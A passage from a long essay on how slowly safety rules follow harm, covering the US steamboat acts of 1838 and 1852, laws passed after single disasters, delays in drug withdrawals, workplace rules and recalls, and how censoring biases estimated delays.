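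In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that January, and the House now agreed to act. Ten weeks after the explosion Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation. It required a boiler inspection every six months but specified no test, pressure limit or metal thickness. The inspector, whom the owner paid five dollars, only had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get up to ten years' hard labour, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

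Very little of this worked as planned. Only the owners paid the inspectors, many of whom barely looked at the boilers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that the Act barred anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats or their engines from serving as inspectors, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. Few victims sued, partly because steamboat owners seldom had enough money to be worth suing. A document that Congress printed after the *Lexington* burned in 1840, killing about 150 people, already called for "more effective legislation".

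The stronger Act came in August 1852, 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people near New York, but a Senate committee had been working on the bill since about 1850. This time Congress specified what the inspectors had to do. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure, to find weak boilers before they burst under steam. A standard new high-pressure boiler could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could put a safety valve out of the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had suggested 35 years earlier. The Act also required a reliable supply of water to the boilers, whether the boat was moving or not, and licences for pilots and engineers.

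Even this law exempted ferries, tugs and canal boats. A supporter who had been in Washington at the time explained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that the bill could not have passed without these exemptions, because of opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". Captains, pilots and engineers soon petitioned against the law. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* was unsympathetic, on the grounds that every company had had time to buy the lifeboats and valves.

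The three delays in the steamboat case were roughly 20 years to notice, 2 to decide and 14 to take effect, counting the Franklin Institute's 1836 report as acceptance of the cause. Practical engineers took longer to accept it. Many of them probably first read the Institute's study in the long extracts that the Patent Office published in 1849, in a report with a print run of 10,000.

### Did the law or the engineers make steamboats safer?

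The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that leaving steamboats unregulated had failed, and that federal law made them safe after public anger and expert advice overcame resistance to government interference. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) gives a similar account and credits the two Acts with a sharp fall in yearly explosions and deaths.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, questioned the first part of Burke's account. They combined Denault's corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled to calculate explosions and deaths per million person-miles for each year from 1825 to 1860. The table averages their yearly rates, and the last column multiplies the death rates by the distances travelled.

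| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 | 18 |
| 1834–38 | 0.023 | 0.25 | 127 |
| 1839–43 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 63 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.11 | 180 |
| 1853–57 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 46 |
| 1858–60 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 115 |

By 1852 the explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths since the late 1820s, mostly without any effective law. A letter in Scientific American said that before the 1852 law "disasters were constantly on the increase". The number of deaths had risen, but traffic had grown about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so the risk of a given journey had fallen.

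To separate the effect of the law from the earlier improvement, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the yearly figures:

log(explosion rate) = constant − 0.176 × year − 1.049 × law + terms for the age and crowding of the boats

With the age and crowding of the boats held constant, the explosion rate fell by about 16% a year, with an extra one-off drop of about 65% from 1853, after the 1852 Act. For deaths, the one-off drop was about 83%. The effect disappeared when the analysis used 1848 or 1850 as the law's starting date, which is what one would expect if the Act was the real cause.

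They also projected the old trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the Act. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual rate had hardly changed. The projected rate would have reached 0.0022 in about 1864 without any new law. On these figures, the Act brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade and prevented about 80 explosions up to 1860.

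Other changes at about the same time as the law weaken this comparison. "Doctor" pumps, which kept the boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked, came into wide use just before 1852, along with better gauges and stronger boiler ends. Nobody can fully separate the effects of this equipment from those of the Act, because the Act required a constant water supply and steam gauges, and so pushed owners to buy equipment that some were buying anyway.

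Legislators also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. The explosion rate more than halved after the Act of 1838 as well, but hardly anyone credits that Act, and Langlois and colleagues never found a statistically significant effect from it. The Act may have done more good than its reputation suggests, or captains may simply have been more careful for a while after the *Moselle* exploded.

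Burke still seems right on the most important point, that the 1852 Act worked. Before the Act, safety was not improving on every measure. Deaths per mile were no lower in 1848–52 than ten years earlier, probably because boats had become bigger and more crowded, so each explosion killed more people. The number of deaths rose again in the late 1850s for much the same reason, although explosions stayed rare.

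People who took part in the debate gave much less reliable estimates. The supporter who wrote to Scientific American in 1853 believed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system since the law took effect that January, compared with about 500 people killed in the same months of 1852. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, mentions more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. Denault's list has 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852 and ten in 1853. Part of the gap must come from counting different rivers and kinds of accident.

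It is harder to say which parts of the Act worked. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the yearly water-pressure test. The pressure limit was probably not effective. Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep them to 170, which is more than the pressure at which a standard boiler had been tested. The Evans safety guard, a warning device that the Treasury had installed on hundreds of boats by 1855, was not effective either. Engineers called it "humbug" and an intolerable nuisance, and had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

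The Act also depended on local officials to enforce it. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. It had a badly patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, many times the number it was built for. More than 1,700 of them probably died. The boiler repair was illegal under the 1852 Act, but nobody stopped the boat from leaving. In 1871 Congress put inspection under central control and allowed inspectors to limit the number of passengers.

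Boilers on land stayed outside these laws. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* complained that the city had adopted no rule in the two years since a terrible explosion, and that hundreds of similar boilers were still in cellars under workshops. Private insurers eventually took on some of the work of preventing explosions. In Britain the first boiler insurance company opened in 1859, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of the country's 100,000 boilers. They had good reason to send inspectors, and Fressoz thinks they controlled the risk effectively, with far more resources than the French state engineers had. Design World dates the American equivalent, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, to the year after the *Sultana*. It counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897, so insurance alone had not solved the problem there.

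### Quick laws after single disasters

The political scientist John Kingdon explains the timing of new laws with the idea of "policy windows". A window opens when a problem becomes impossible to ignore, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, but it soon closes. The *Helen McGregor* explosion made the problem impossible to ignore in 1830, but engineers did not agree on a solution, so Congress paid for research. By 1852 all three conditions were met.

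Many later disasters produced a law or treaty within two years, and in nearly every case most of the work had been done beforehand.

| Disaster | Response | Time between them | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | First Steamboat Act | 10 weeks | A bill that the Senate had passed in January |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | Second Steamboat Act | 33 days | Two years of committee work |
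| *Titanic*, April 1912 | Safety convention of 1914 | 21 months | Separate national rules |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | US drug law of 1938 | 8 months | A bill stuck in Congress since 1933 |
| Thalidomide, November 1961 | US drug law of 1962 | 11 months | Senate hearings and a bill on the drug industry |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two treaties | 5 months | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
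| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | 17 months | Years of failed bills on oil spills |

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid form of an antibacterial drug. Its American manufacturer dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company sold the product without doing any. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the remaining bottles only because they were labelled "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it did not. From 1938 companies had to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

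That law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey at the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for more safety data and refused to approve the drug, according to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on how industries respond to regulation. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

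Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. This was probably a good idea, but it had little to do with thalidomide's dangers, since the drug was an effective sedative. It is also hard to show that the law reduced harm from drugs like thalidomide, because the United States had largely escaped that harm before the law passed. Dangerous drugs still reached the market after 1962, and many were later withdrawn.

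When the *Titanic* sank, about 1,500 people died, and the ship had lifeboat places for only about half of those on board. Shipping companies added lifeboats within weeks. In January 1914 thirteen countries signed a convention requiring lifeboat places for everybody, a constant radio watch and an ice patrol. The First World War began that summer and the convention never fully came into force, although some countries adopted parts of it and the ice patrol still operates. A replacement followed in 1929. The weight of extra lifeboats probably contributed to a later disaster. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, a passenger ship that was already top-heavy, rolled over at her dock in Chicago soon after her owners had added more boats and rafts, and more than 800 people died.

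The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how a quick fix can fail when nobody knows the cause. It entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and the airline grounded the rest while engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. Keeping the aircraft on the ground then prevented more deaths without a new law. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly filled and emptied it to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The metal split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that the cabin was failing from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

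In nuclear power, the responses were quick but not always aimed at making reactors safer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, released too little radiation to cause any measurable harm. By that December, the American industry had set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in which plant operators reviewed one another's work. Regulation had already been getting stricter before the accident, according to AI Impacts. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties, under which a country must warn others of a nuclear accident and can ask them for help. Both were useful, but they applied only after an accident. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

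In March 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about ten million gallons of crude oil. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required oil tankers to have double hulls so that a ship could scrape a rock without losing its cargo. Because new tankers are expensive and old ones last for decades, Congress let the last single-hulled ships operate until 2015, so the rule took 25 years to take full effect.

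### Car deaths and the slow arrival of seat belts

By the mid-1960s close to 50,000 people were dying on American roads each year, which meant that every eleven or twelve days the roads killed as many people as the sinking of the *Titanic*. But they died one or a few at a time, all over the country, and no single crash could shock legislators into acting as the *Moselle* disaster had. In Hunter's view, the shock of individual disasters close to home moved legislators to regulate steamboats much more than any calculation of total deaths did.

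An electric taxi killed a man in New York in 1899, which is usually counted as the first American car death. By the end of the 1950s, Nils Bohlin at Volvo had designed a good safeguard, the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Belts also do little good if people don't wear them. The Australian state of Victoria made drivers and passengers wear them in 1970, but American states began to do so only in the 1980s.

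A scandal made it possible to pass a national car safety law in the United States. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book accusing General Motors of selling cars it knew to be dangerous. The company hired private detectives to look into Nader's sex life and politics. When this came out, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee, and Congress passed the law in 1966. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* concludes from such cases that safety comes from regulation rather than markets.

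The figures for car deaths support a weaker version of that claim. Langlois and colleagues give American deaths per million vehicle-miles as 0.182 in the mid-1920s and 0.055 in 1967, so the rate fell by about 70% before Congress required seat belts. Better roads, brakes, tyres and hospitals presumably account for much of that. But the rate fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, and then by 39% in the next ten years. The new safety rules were probably one cause of the faster fall, but the government also lowered the national speed limit in 1974 to save fuel, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

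For both steamboats and cars, the risk per mile fell for decades with little regulation, then fell more slowly, then fell faster again after a law set specific technical requirements. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that people disagree about whether regulation or private improvement makes travel safer partly because they look at different decades.

### Whether industries learn from accidents

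Nuclear power has the most detailed record of whether a whole industry became safer after its worst accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and tracked the yearly rate of costly ones per operating reactor. The rate fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped clearly after Chernobyl, to about 0.003, or roughly one costly accident a year across the world's several hundred reactors.

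After Three Mile Island, medium-sized losses from nuclear accidents became less common, but the largest losses became larger compared with the rest. Fukushima, in 2011, accounts for about 60% of all the damage in the collection. The industry may have learned to prevent or contain the ordinary failures it saw fairly often, but learned much less about rare combinations of failures. However, there were only two or three very large accidents, so chance could also explain much of this pattern.

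Airlines have far more accidents and near misses to study. Haunschild and Sullivan found that among American airlines from 1983 to 1997, an airline's accident rate fell more after a run of problems with varied causes than after a run with similar ones. They thought that varied causes led people to investigate properly, while similar ones made it easy to blame the pilot and investigate no further. This effect appeared mostly in specialist airlines. Larger and more general airlines seemed to learn more from other companies' accidents and from better technology.

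Neither study can show what would have happened without the accidents. New reactors and aircraft were replacing old ones throughout, and the newer designs would probably have been safer anyway. The steamboat figures are better in this one respect because they include 27 years of data from before the law, enough to estimate a trend. For the *Titanic*, sulfanilamide and thalidomide, the usual evidence that the new rules worked is that the same disaster has not happened again. This is weak evidence because such disasters were already rare.

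### Five conditions for an international agreement

A national law is not enough when a hazard in one country can hurt people in another. Writers on AI governance have studied which past disasters led to international agreements, some of them hoping that a warning event would persuade governments to cooperate. One proposal lists five conditions: a suitable international institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main countries' political interests align, and somebody has a solution ready.

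Chernobyl meets all five conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, and the Soviet Union was a member. After workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the accident, nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The Soviet government had tried to hide the accident, but it was also starting to present itself as more open. The Agency's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 gave the negotiators a starting point. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, signed two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, meets the conditions about equally well.

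When the Three Mile Island accident happened, an international institution already existed and the cause was clear, but the accident did no harm abroad and no treaty followed. Fukushima did most of its damage inside Japan and led to a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 did harm worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Countries adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, more than five years after the first cases, but the United States did not join and the treaty has no means of enforcement. Missing conditions may therefore delay and weaken an agreement without preventing it.

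The *Titanic* and the *Exxon Valdez* fit less well. In 1912 there was no permanent international body for safety at sea, and Britain invited other governments to London. The *Exxon Valdez* spill happened entirely in American waters, yet by 1992 the International Maritime Organization had adopted double-hull rules for tankers worldwide. Shipowners who wanted to deliver oil to the United States had to meet the American standard anyway, which made a common international rule more attractive. A large enough market can apparently help lead countries to adopt common rules, as cross-border harm does in the other cases.

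Thalidomide was on sale in 46 countries, and its effects were well established by the end of 1961. It did not lead to a treaty because each government could take the drug off its own market and change its own approval rules. Cross-border harm seems to require a treaty only when a country cannot protect its people by acting alone, as with fallout or a virus.

The list of conditions comes from a few well-known cases, most of which are also used here to test it, so a good fit does not prove much. Political interests are the hardest condition to judge in advance. Few people in the early 1980s would have expected the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to push for a strong treaty on ozone. After the treaty was signed, it was easy to explain that support by pointing to the chemical companies that had found profitable substitutes and the officials who had taken the science seriously.

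## Delays measured across many drugs, pollutants and workplace rules

The *Moselle* explosion led to a law within ten weeks, while drivers could still buy leaded petrol 97 years after it first killed workers. Neither case gives a typical delay. To estimate one, researchers have collected dates for hundreds of medicines and for smaller sets of pollutants, workplace rules and medical devices. Most of the averages they report are between one and fourteen years, but each sample measures a different part of the delay, and most leave out the slowest cases.

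### Withdrawn medicines

The largest sample comes from the Oxford team that studied metamizole. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, textbooks and medical journals for prescription drugs withdrawn because of side effects. They started with 644 products and kept 462. Most of the rest were herbal or non-prescription products, or drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each drug they kept, they looked for the earliest published report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal.

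The table gives the median delays in years. The brackets show the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the drugs.

| Delay | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported side effect | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported side effect to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first two medians do not add up to the third, because a drug in the middle of one ranking may not be in the middle of another. Half the drugs had left the market in at least one country within about six years of the first report, but a quarter took 15 years or more.

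Doctors reported side effects sooner for newer drugs. Since the 1960s regulators have built up international databases of suspected reactions, and a new drug now probably reaches more patients, so a rare side effect shows up earlier. But confirming a suspected side effect and deciding what to do about it took about as long as before. Among drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time between the first report and the first withdrawal, and the drugs with the quickest first reports were not withdrawn any sooner after those reports.

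One reason may be that a follow-up study takes much more work than a first report. The first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, and often nobody goes on to investigate whether the drug was to blame. In their earlier study of drug deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals described in 1997. Researchers had never investigated 52 of them further.

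Regulators may also have come to expect better evidence. For 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports. That share was 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although this group included only 26 drugs. Controlled studies take time, so regulators may have used the years gained from earlier warnings to check those warnings. The dates cannot show whether that was a good use of the time. The Oxford team would prefer regulators to suspend a drug while they check. This happened with natalizumab, which left the market after patients died and later returned with new safeguards.

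Deaths seem to make regulators and companies act faster. The team's 2015 study covers 95 drugs whose withdrawal was attributed at least partly to deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 (38%) left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 12 (15%) in the second year and 38 (47%) later. The median delay is between one and two years, compared with three years for side effects of all kinds in drugs launched after 1960. But this delay did not get consistently shorter over 60 years either.

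Drugs that killed through overdose were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a smaller study of 25 weight-loss drugs by the same team, shows a similar pattern. The median delay after the first report was six months for drugs that damaged the heart and seven years for drugs that people abused or came to depend on. Harm from overdose or abuse is easier to blame on the user, which may explain some of the delay. Some of it may also be reasonable, since a sedative that is deadly only in overdose still helps the patients who take it as directed.

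The study of weight-loss drugs reports a median delay of 11 years, but the dates it lists for each drug give a median of about 4. It also counts sibutramine as having no delay because Italy suspended the drug in 2002, the year the first report appeared, but the rest of Europe and the United States kept it on the market until 2010. Reports of heart valve disease with benfluorex began in 2003, and European regulators withdrew the drug in 2009, 33 years after its launch. By one estimate, it killed at least 1,300 people in France.

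All these delays are measured only until the first country acts, and others often do not follow. Only 43 of the 462 drugs (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. In *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019) looked for the same drugs on governments' lists of the medicines their health systems most need. They found 97, including 11 that had supposedly been withdrawn worldwide. Thioridazine, a psychiatric drug that can disturb heart rhythm, was on 39 national lists despite its worldwide withdrawal in 2005. Some of the lists were several years old, and doctors do not necessarily prescribe every drug listed.

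The differences persist even between rich countries. Bindel and Seifert's *US postmarketed drug removals* (2026) counts 78 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has withdrawn since 1955, 15 of which are still approved in at least one European Union country.

A long delay is not always a failure. The longest in the 2015 study was for phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy drug, which Sweden withdrew 56 years after the first report of a death in 1929. Yet Charles and colleagues left phenobarbital out of their count because the World Health Organization recommends it as an essential medicine. Many doctors accept its risk, as they do with metamizole.

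Regulators also withdraw only about 5–7% of the drugs they issue safety alerts about, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*. A third of the Spanish alerts led to restrictions on a drug's use, and almost half of the medicines got new safety information. Some of these milder measures may have protected patients years before a withdrawal.

### Twelve pollutants

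Pollutants seldom have a date as definite as a drug's withdrawal, so Halden's *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis* measures concern about them by counting scientific papers. The 12 contaminants it covers include the pesticide DDT, the antibacterial agent triclosan, and MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead. By its definition, a contaminant begins to "emerge" when, after at least seven years of background interest, the number of papers about it rises in at least four out of five years, by an average of 17% or more a year. The peak of concern is the year with the most papers.

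Ten of the 12 contaminants had peaked by 2013. They took an average of 14.1 years to go from obscurity to the peak (standard deviation 3.6 years). The timing was fairly regular for substances as different as rocket fuel residues and the infectious proteins that cause BSE, but the sample is small and Halden picked well-known cases.

The peak in papers about a substance is a poor guide to when safeguards arrived. The US government first restricted DDT near water in 1957, four years before papers about it began to multiply, and its general ban took effect at the end of 1972, the peak year. For trichloroacetic acid, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water, federal rules came in 1998 and again in 2005–06, but papers peaked in 2009. Bindel and Seifert see even less of a connection for medicines. Among drugs with a single peak in publications, the peak came an average of 15 years before or after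 the drug's removal from the US market.

The 14 years also leave out the time when a chemical was in use but nobody was looking for it, so any harm it did then isn't counted. Manufacturers had used triclocarban, another antibacterial agent, for almost half a century before chemists developed a simple way to detect it in the environment in 2004.

Halden used the pattern to forecast that papers on microplastics, which began to multiply in 2008, would peak in 2022, give or take four years. The 2022 estimate was probably too early. *A bibliometric analysis of microplastic pollution in aquatic environments* counts 2 papers on microplastics in water in 2013 and 289 in 2023, and research on the subject seems to have kept growing since. But it is too soon to call the forecast wrong, because its range runs to the end of 2026 and a peak is recognisable only after a few years of decline. Counting papers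 also tends to put the peak late, because scientists publish more every year about almost everything.

### Workplace rules and car defects

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for most American workplaces, completed 58 major rules between 1981 and 2010. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these rules took an average of 7 years and 9 months, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Those times run from OSHA's first public notice that it was working on a rule to the publication of the final text.

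OSHA must show that every affected industry can meet a rule, both technically and financially, and this takes up much of that time. Its staff usually gather the evidence by visiting workplaces, but only where the employer agrees. Getting approval for a survey takes at least a year. The White House budget office then reviews the draft, and employers and unions may cross-examine witnesses at the public hearings. On average, the final rule came 3 years and 3 months after the proposed one.

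Deadlines may speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of the 58 rules, and those nine took 4 years and 7 months on average, about half as long as the others. But at least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference. Working quickly can also produce a rule that fails in court, as happened with the fastest health rule, a 15-month update of exposure limits for chemicals.

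Michael Silverstein, a doctor and former policy director at OSHA, described the consequences to a Senate committee soon after the audit appeared. By then, OSHA's limits for more than 400 chemicals were almost forty years old. According to *Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH* (Silverstein, 2012), federal investigators asked OSHA in 2006 for a rule on combustible dust, after fires and explosions had killed 119 workers. OSHA still had no such rule two years later, when a sugar dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 more.

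Silverstein also pointed out that OSHA's early rules on asbestos, lead, arsenic and cotton dust each took only one to four years. Congress and several presidents added procedures from 1980 on. If those are the main cause of the later delays, the average of nearly eight years describes one agency under one set of laws and is a poor guide to how long safety rules take in general. However, the auditors found no steady trend after 1981. The average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s.

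In 2014 OSHA and the government's workplace research institute agreed to cooperate more closely, as GAO had recommended, but new rules still take years. In 2021 OSHA formally began work on a rule to protect workers from heat, and the rule was still unfinished in July 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agenda listed a rule on violence against health care workers under "long-term actions".

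The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration must investigate a car defect before it can try to force a recall. An audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the agency had missed its own time targets for all five types of investigation examined. In the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 investigations were late, Global News reports. Preliminary evaluations stayed open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and the engineering analyses that may follow stayed open for an average of 1,001 days against a target of one year, according to Insurance Journal (2023). At those averages, investigating a defect through both stages would take more than four years.

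### Cases that have not ended yet

The auditors' average leaves out one of OSHA's slowest rules, on silica dust, because they counted only finished rules. Silica dust, which comes from sand and stone, scars the lungs and can cause lung cancer. OSHA announced in 1974 that it would strengthen its silica rule, but it had not published a proposal when the auditors reported in 2012. It issued the rule in 2016, about 41 years after it started. Adding silica to the other 58 rules would raise the average by nearly seven months.

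The auditors mentioned silica, but dated the start of the work to 1997, so the length of this delay depends on which start date is used. Silverstein multiplied OSHA's early estimate of 60 preventable deaths a year by 41 years and got nearly 2,500 deaths. That assumes a rule could have worked from the day OSHA first announced it.

Silica is a case of censoring, and an invented example shows how much censoring can distort a median delay. Suppose ten drugs are all first reported to cause serious harm in 2000. Regulators withdraw six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 years. The other four are still on sale at the end of 2010, when a researcher lists the withdrawn drugs. The median delay on that list is 3.5 years. Among all ten drugs, however, the fifth-shortest delay is 6 years and the sixth is 9, so the real median is 7.5 years. The researcher can calculate this without knowing when the last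 four will be withdrawn, because each has already stayed on sale for more than 9 years.

Real drugs do not all get their first report in the same year. Suppose instead that two of the four drugs still on sale had theirs in 2005, so that nobody has yet followed them for more than about five years. Statisticians usually handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of drugs that remain after each withdrawal:

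share still on sale after t years = (1 − w₁/n₁) × (1 − w₂/n₂) × …

Each w is the number of drugs withdrawn at one point in time up to t, and each n is the number still on sale and under observation just before it. After four years the share still on sale is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60%. At six years regulators withdraw one of the four drugs still under observation, which leaves 60% × 3/4, or 45%. That is below half, so the estimated median is 6 years, which is less exact than before but much better than 3.5.

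The Oxford team could not easily have done this with real medicines, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful drugs still on sale. A list of all approved drugs would not work as a substitute, because fewer than 2% of the drugs that American regulators approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn, and most of the others presumably never needed to be.

Leaving out unfinished cases can also create a false trend. The Oxford list includes withdrawals only up to 2013, so a drug with its first report of harm in 1980 could appear after a delay of up to 33 years, but a drug with its first report in 2008 could appear only if the delay was five years or less. Delays will therefore look shorter for recent drugs even if nothing has changed, which probably explains part of the difference between the six-year median for all drugs and the three-year median for newer ones.

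Some of the apparent progress in spotting side effects may come from the same bias. The list also leaves out nearly everything withdrawn before 1950, so a drug introduced in 1900 usually had to stay on the market for at least 50 years to be included. Ethyl nitrite, a fever remedy, was in use by 1850, and the first report of a death from it dates from 1977. The team's conclusion about slow decisions is more reliable, because they saw no consistent improvement even though the bias makes recent decisions look quick.

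Other biases make regulators look slower than they were. Counting from the earliest report of a side effect can do this, because that report, like the first warnings about asbestos, may look important only in hindsight. The Spanish study of drug alerts counts from the first report that pointed towards withdrawal, which could be much later than the first report of any kind. This might be why it cites a median of only about one year.

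Researchers can deal with censoring more easily for medical devices, because they can follow every device from its approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that American regulators approved between 2008 and 2017, including those that were never recalled. Within nine years, companies had recalled 12.6% of the devices cleared through the quicker 510(k) route and 32% of those that went through the full review for high-risk devices. For the most serious type of recall, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. These figures are more trustworthy than a median delay among recalled devices, but they measure the chance that a device will be recalled by a certain age, so we can learn little from them about how long a dangerous device stays in use.

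Studies of newer devices can miss recalls that happen later. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, the recall rate was 13.2% for devices cleared in 2013 and lower for those cleared between 2020 and 2023, possibly just because the newer ones had had less time to fail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports 43 recalls among 903 medical devices that use AI, with a median of 1.2 years between approval and recall. Many of the 903 were quite new, so any slow recalls had not happened yet.

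### Why the averages cannot be combined

It would be convenient to average all these results into one typical delay, but they measure different things.

| Sample | Count starts | Count ends | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn drugs | First published report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | 6 years (median) |
| 81 drugs linked to deaths | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | 1 to 2 years (median) |
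| 10 pollutants | Papers begin a sustained rise | Year with the most papers | 14 years (mean) |
| 58 workplace rules | OSHA's first public notice | Final rule | 7.8 years (mean) |
| Car defects, first stage | Investigation opens | Preliminary evaluation ends | 1.7 years (mean) |
| 43 recalled AI medical devices | Approval | Recall | 1.2 years (median) |

The workplace figure covers only part of the time to decide because it starts when OSHA announces a rule, usually long after someone first knew of the danger. People have known since ancient times, for example, that silica dust damages the lungs. The figure for devices starts at approval, so it includes time before any harm had happened. The pollutant figure ends with a peak in attention, which may come years before or after a rule.

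The 14 years for a pollutant to reach peak concern and the nearly 8 years for a rule also can't be added to give a total delay of about 22 years. The two periods can overlap, as they did for DDT, which was first restricted before concern rose. Many of the 58 workplace rules have nothing to do with pollution, including the slowest, a scaffolding rule that took 19 years.

None of the samples covers the whole response lag, from the first serious harm to a measured fall in harm, so their averages can leave out much of it. OSHA has checked the results of a few of its rules, including one that requires employers to lock heavy machines so that nobody can switch them on while a worker is cleaning or repairing them. OSHA began work on this rule in 1977 and finished in 1989, which the audit records as a delay of 12.7 years. Before the rule, machines that started unexpectedly killed about 144 workers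 a year, and a review in 2000 concluded that the rule had cut these deaths by between 20% and 55%. Factory machines had been killing the people who cleaned them since long before 1977, so the full response lag must be several times longer than 12.7 years, but nobody knows when the first of those deaths happened.

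## Which harms were stopped before the damage was permanent

A safeguard as slow as OSHA's machine rule can still come in time, depending on how fast the damage builds up and how long it lasts.

The table sorts ten cases by what happened to a whole population or the whole world. A case can count as recoverable at that level even if the technology killed people.

| Case | Outcome | Reason for the placing |
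|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Stopped before serious harm | Scientists paused before any known injury, though there may have been little to stop |
| Ozone layer | Stopped while recoverable | The chemicals are declining and ozone should return to 1980 levels this century |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | Stopped while recoverable | Radiation doses fell soon after the 1963 treaty |
| Antarctic blue whales | Stopped while recoverable, barely | A few hundred survived and their numbers have grown |
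| PCBs | Too late | Bans cut new pollution, but the old pollution is still in the food chain |
| PFAS | Too late | They hardly break down, and companies still make many of them |
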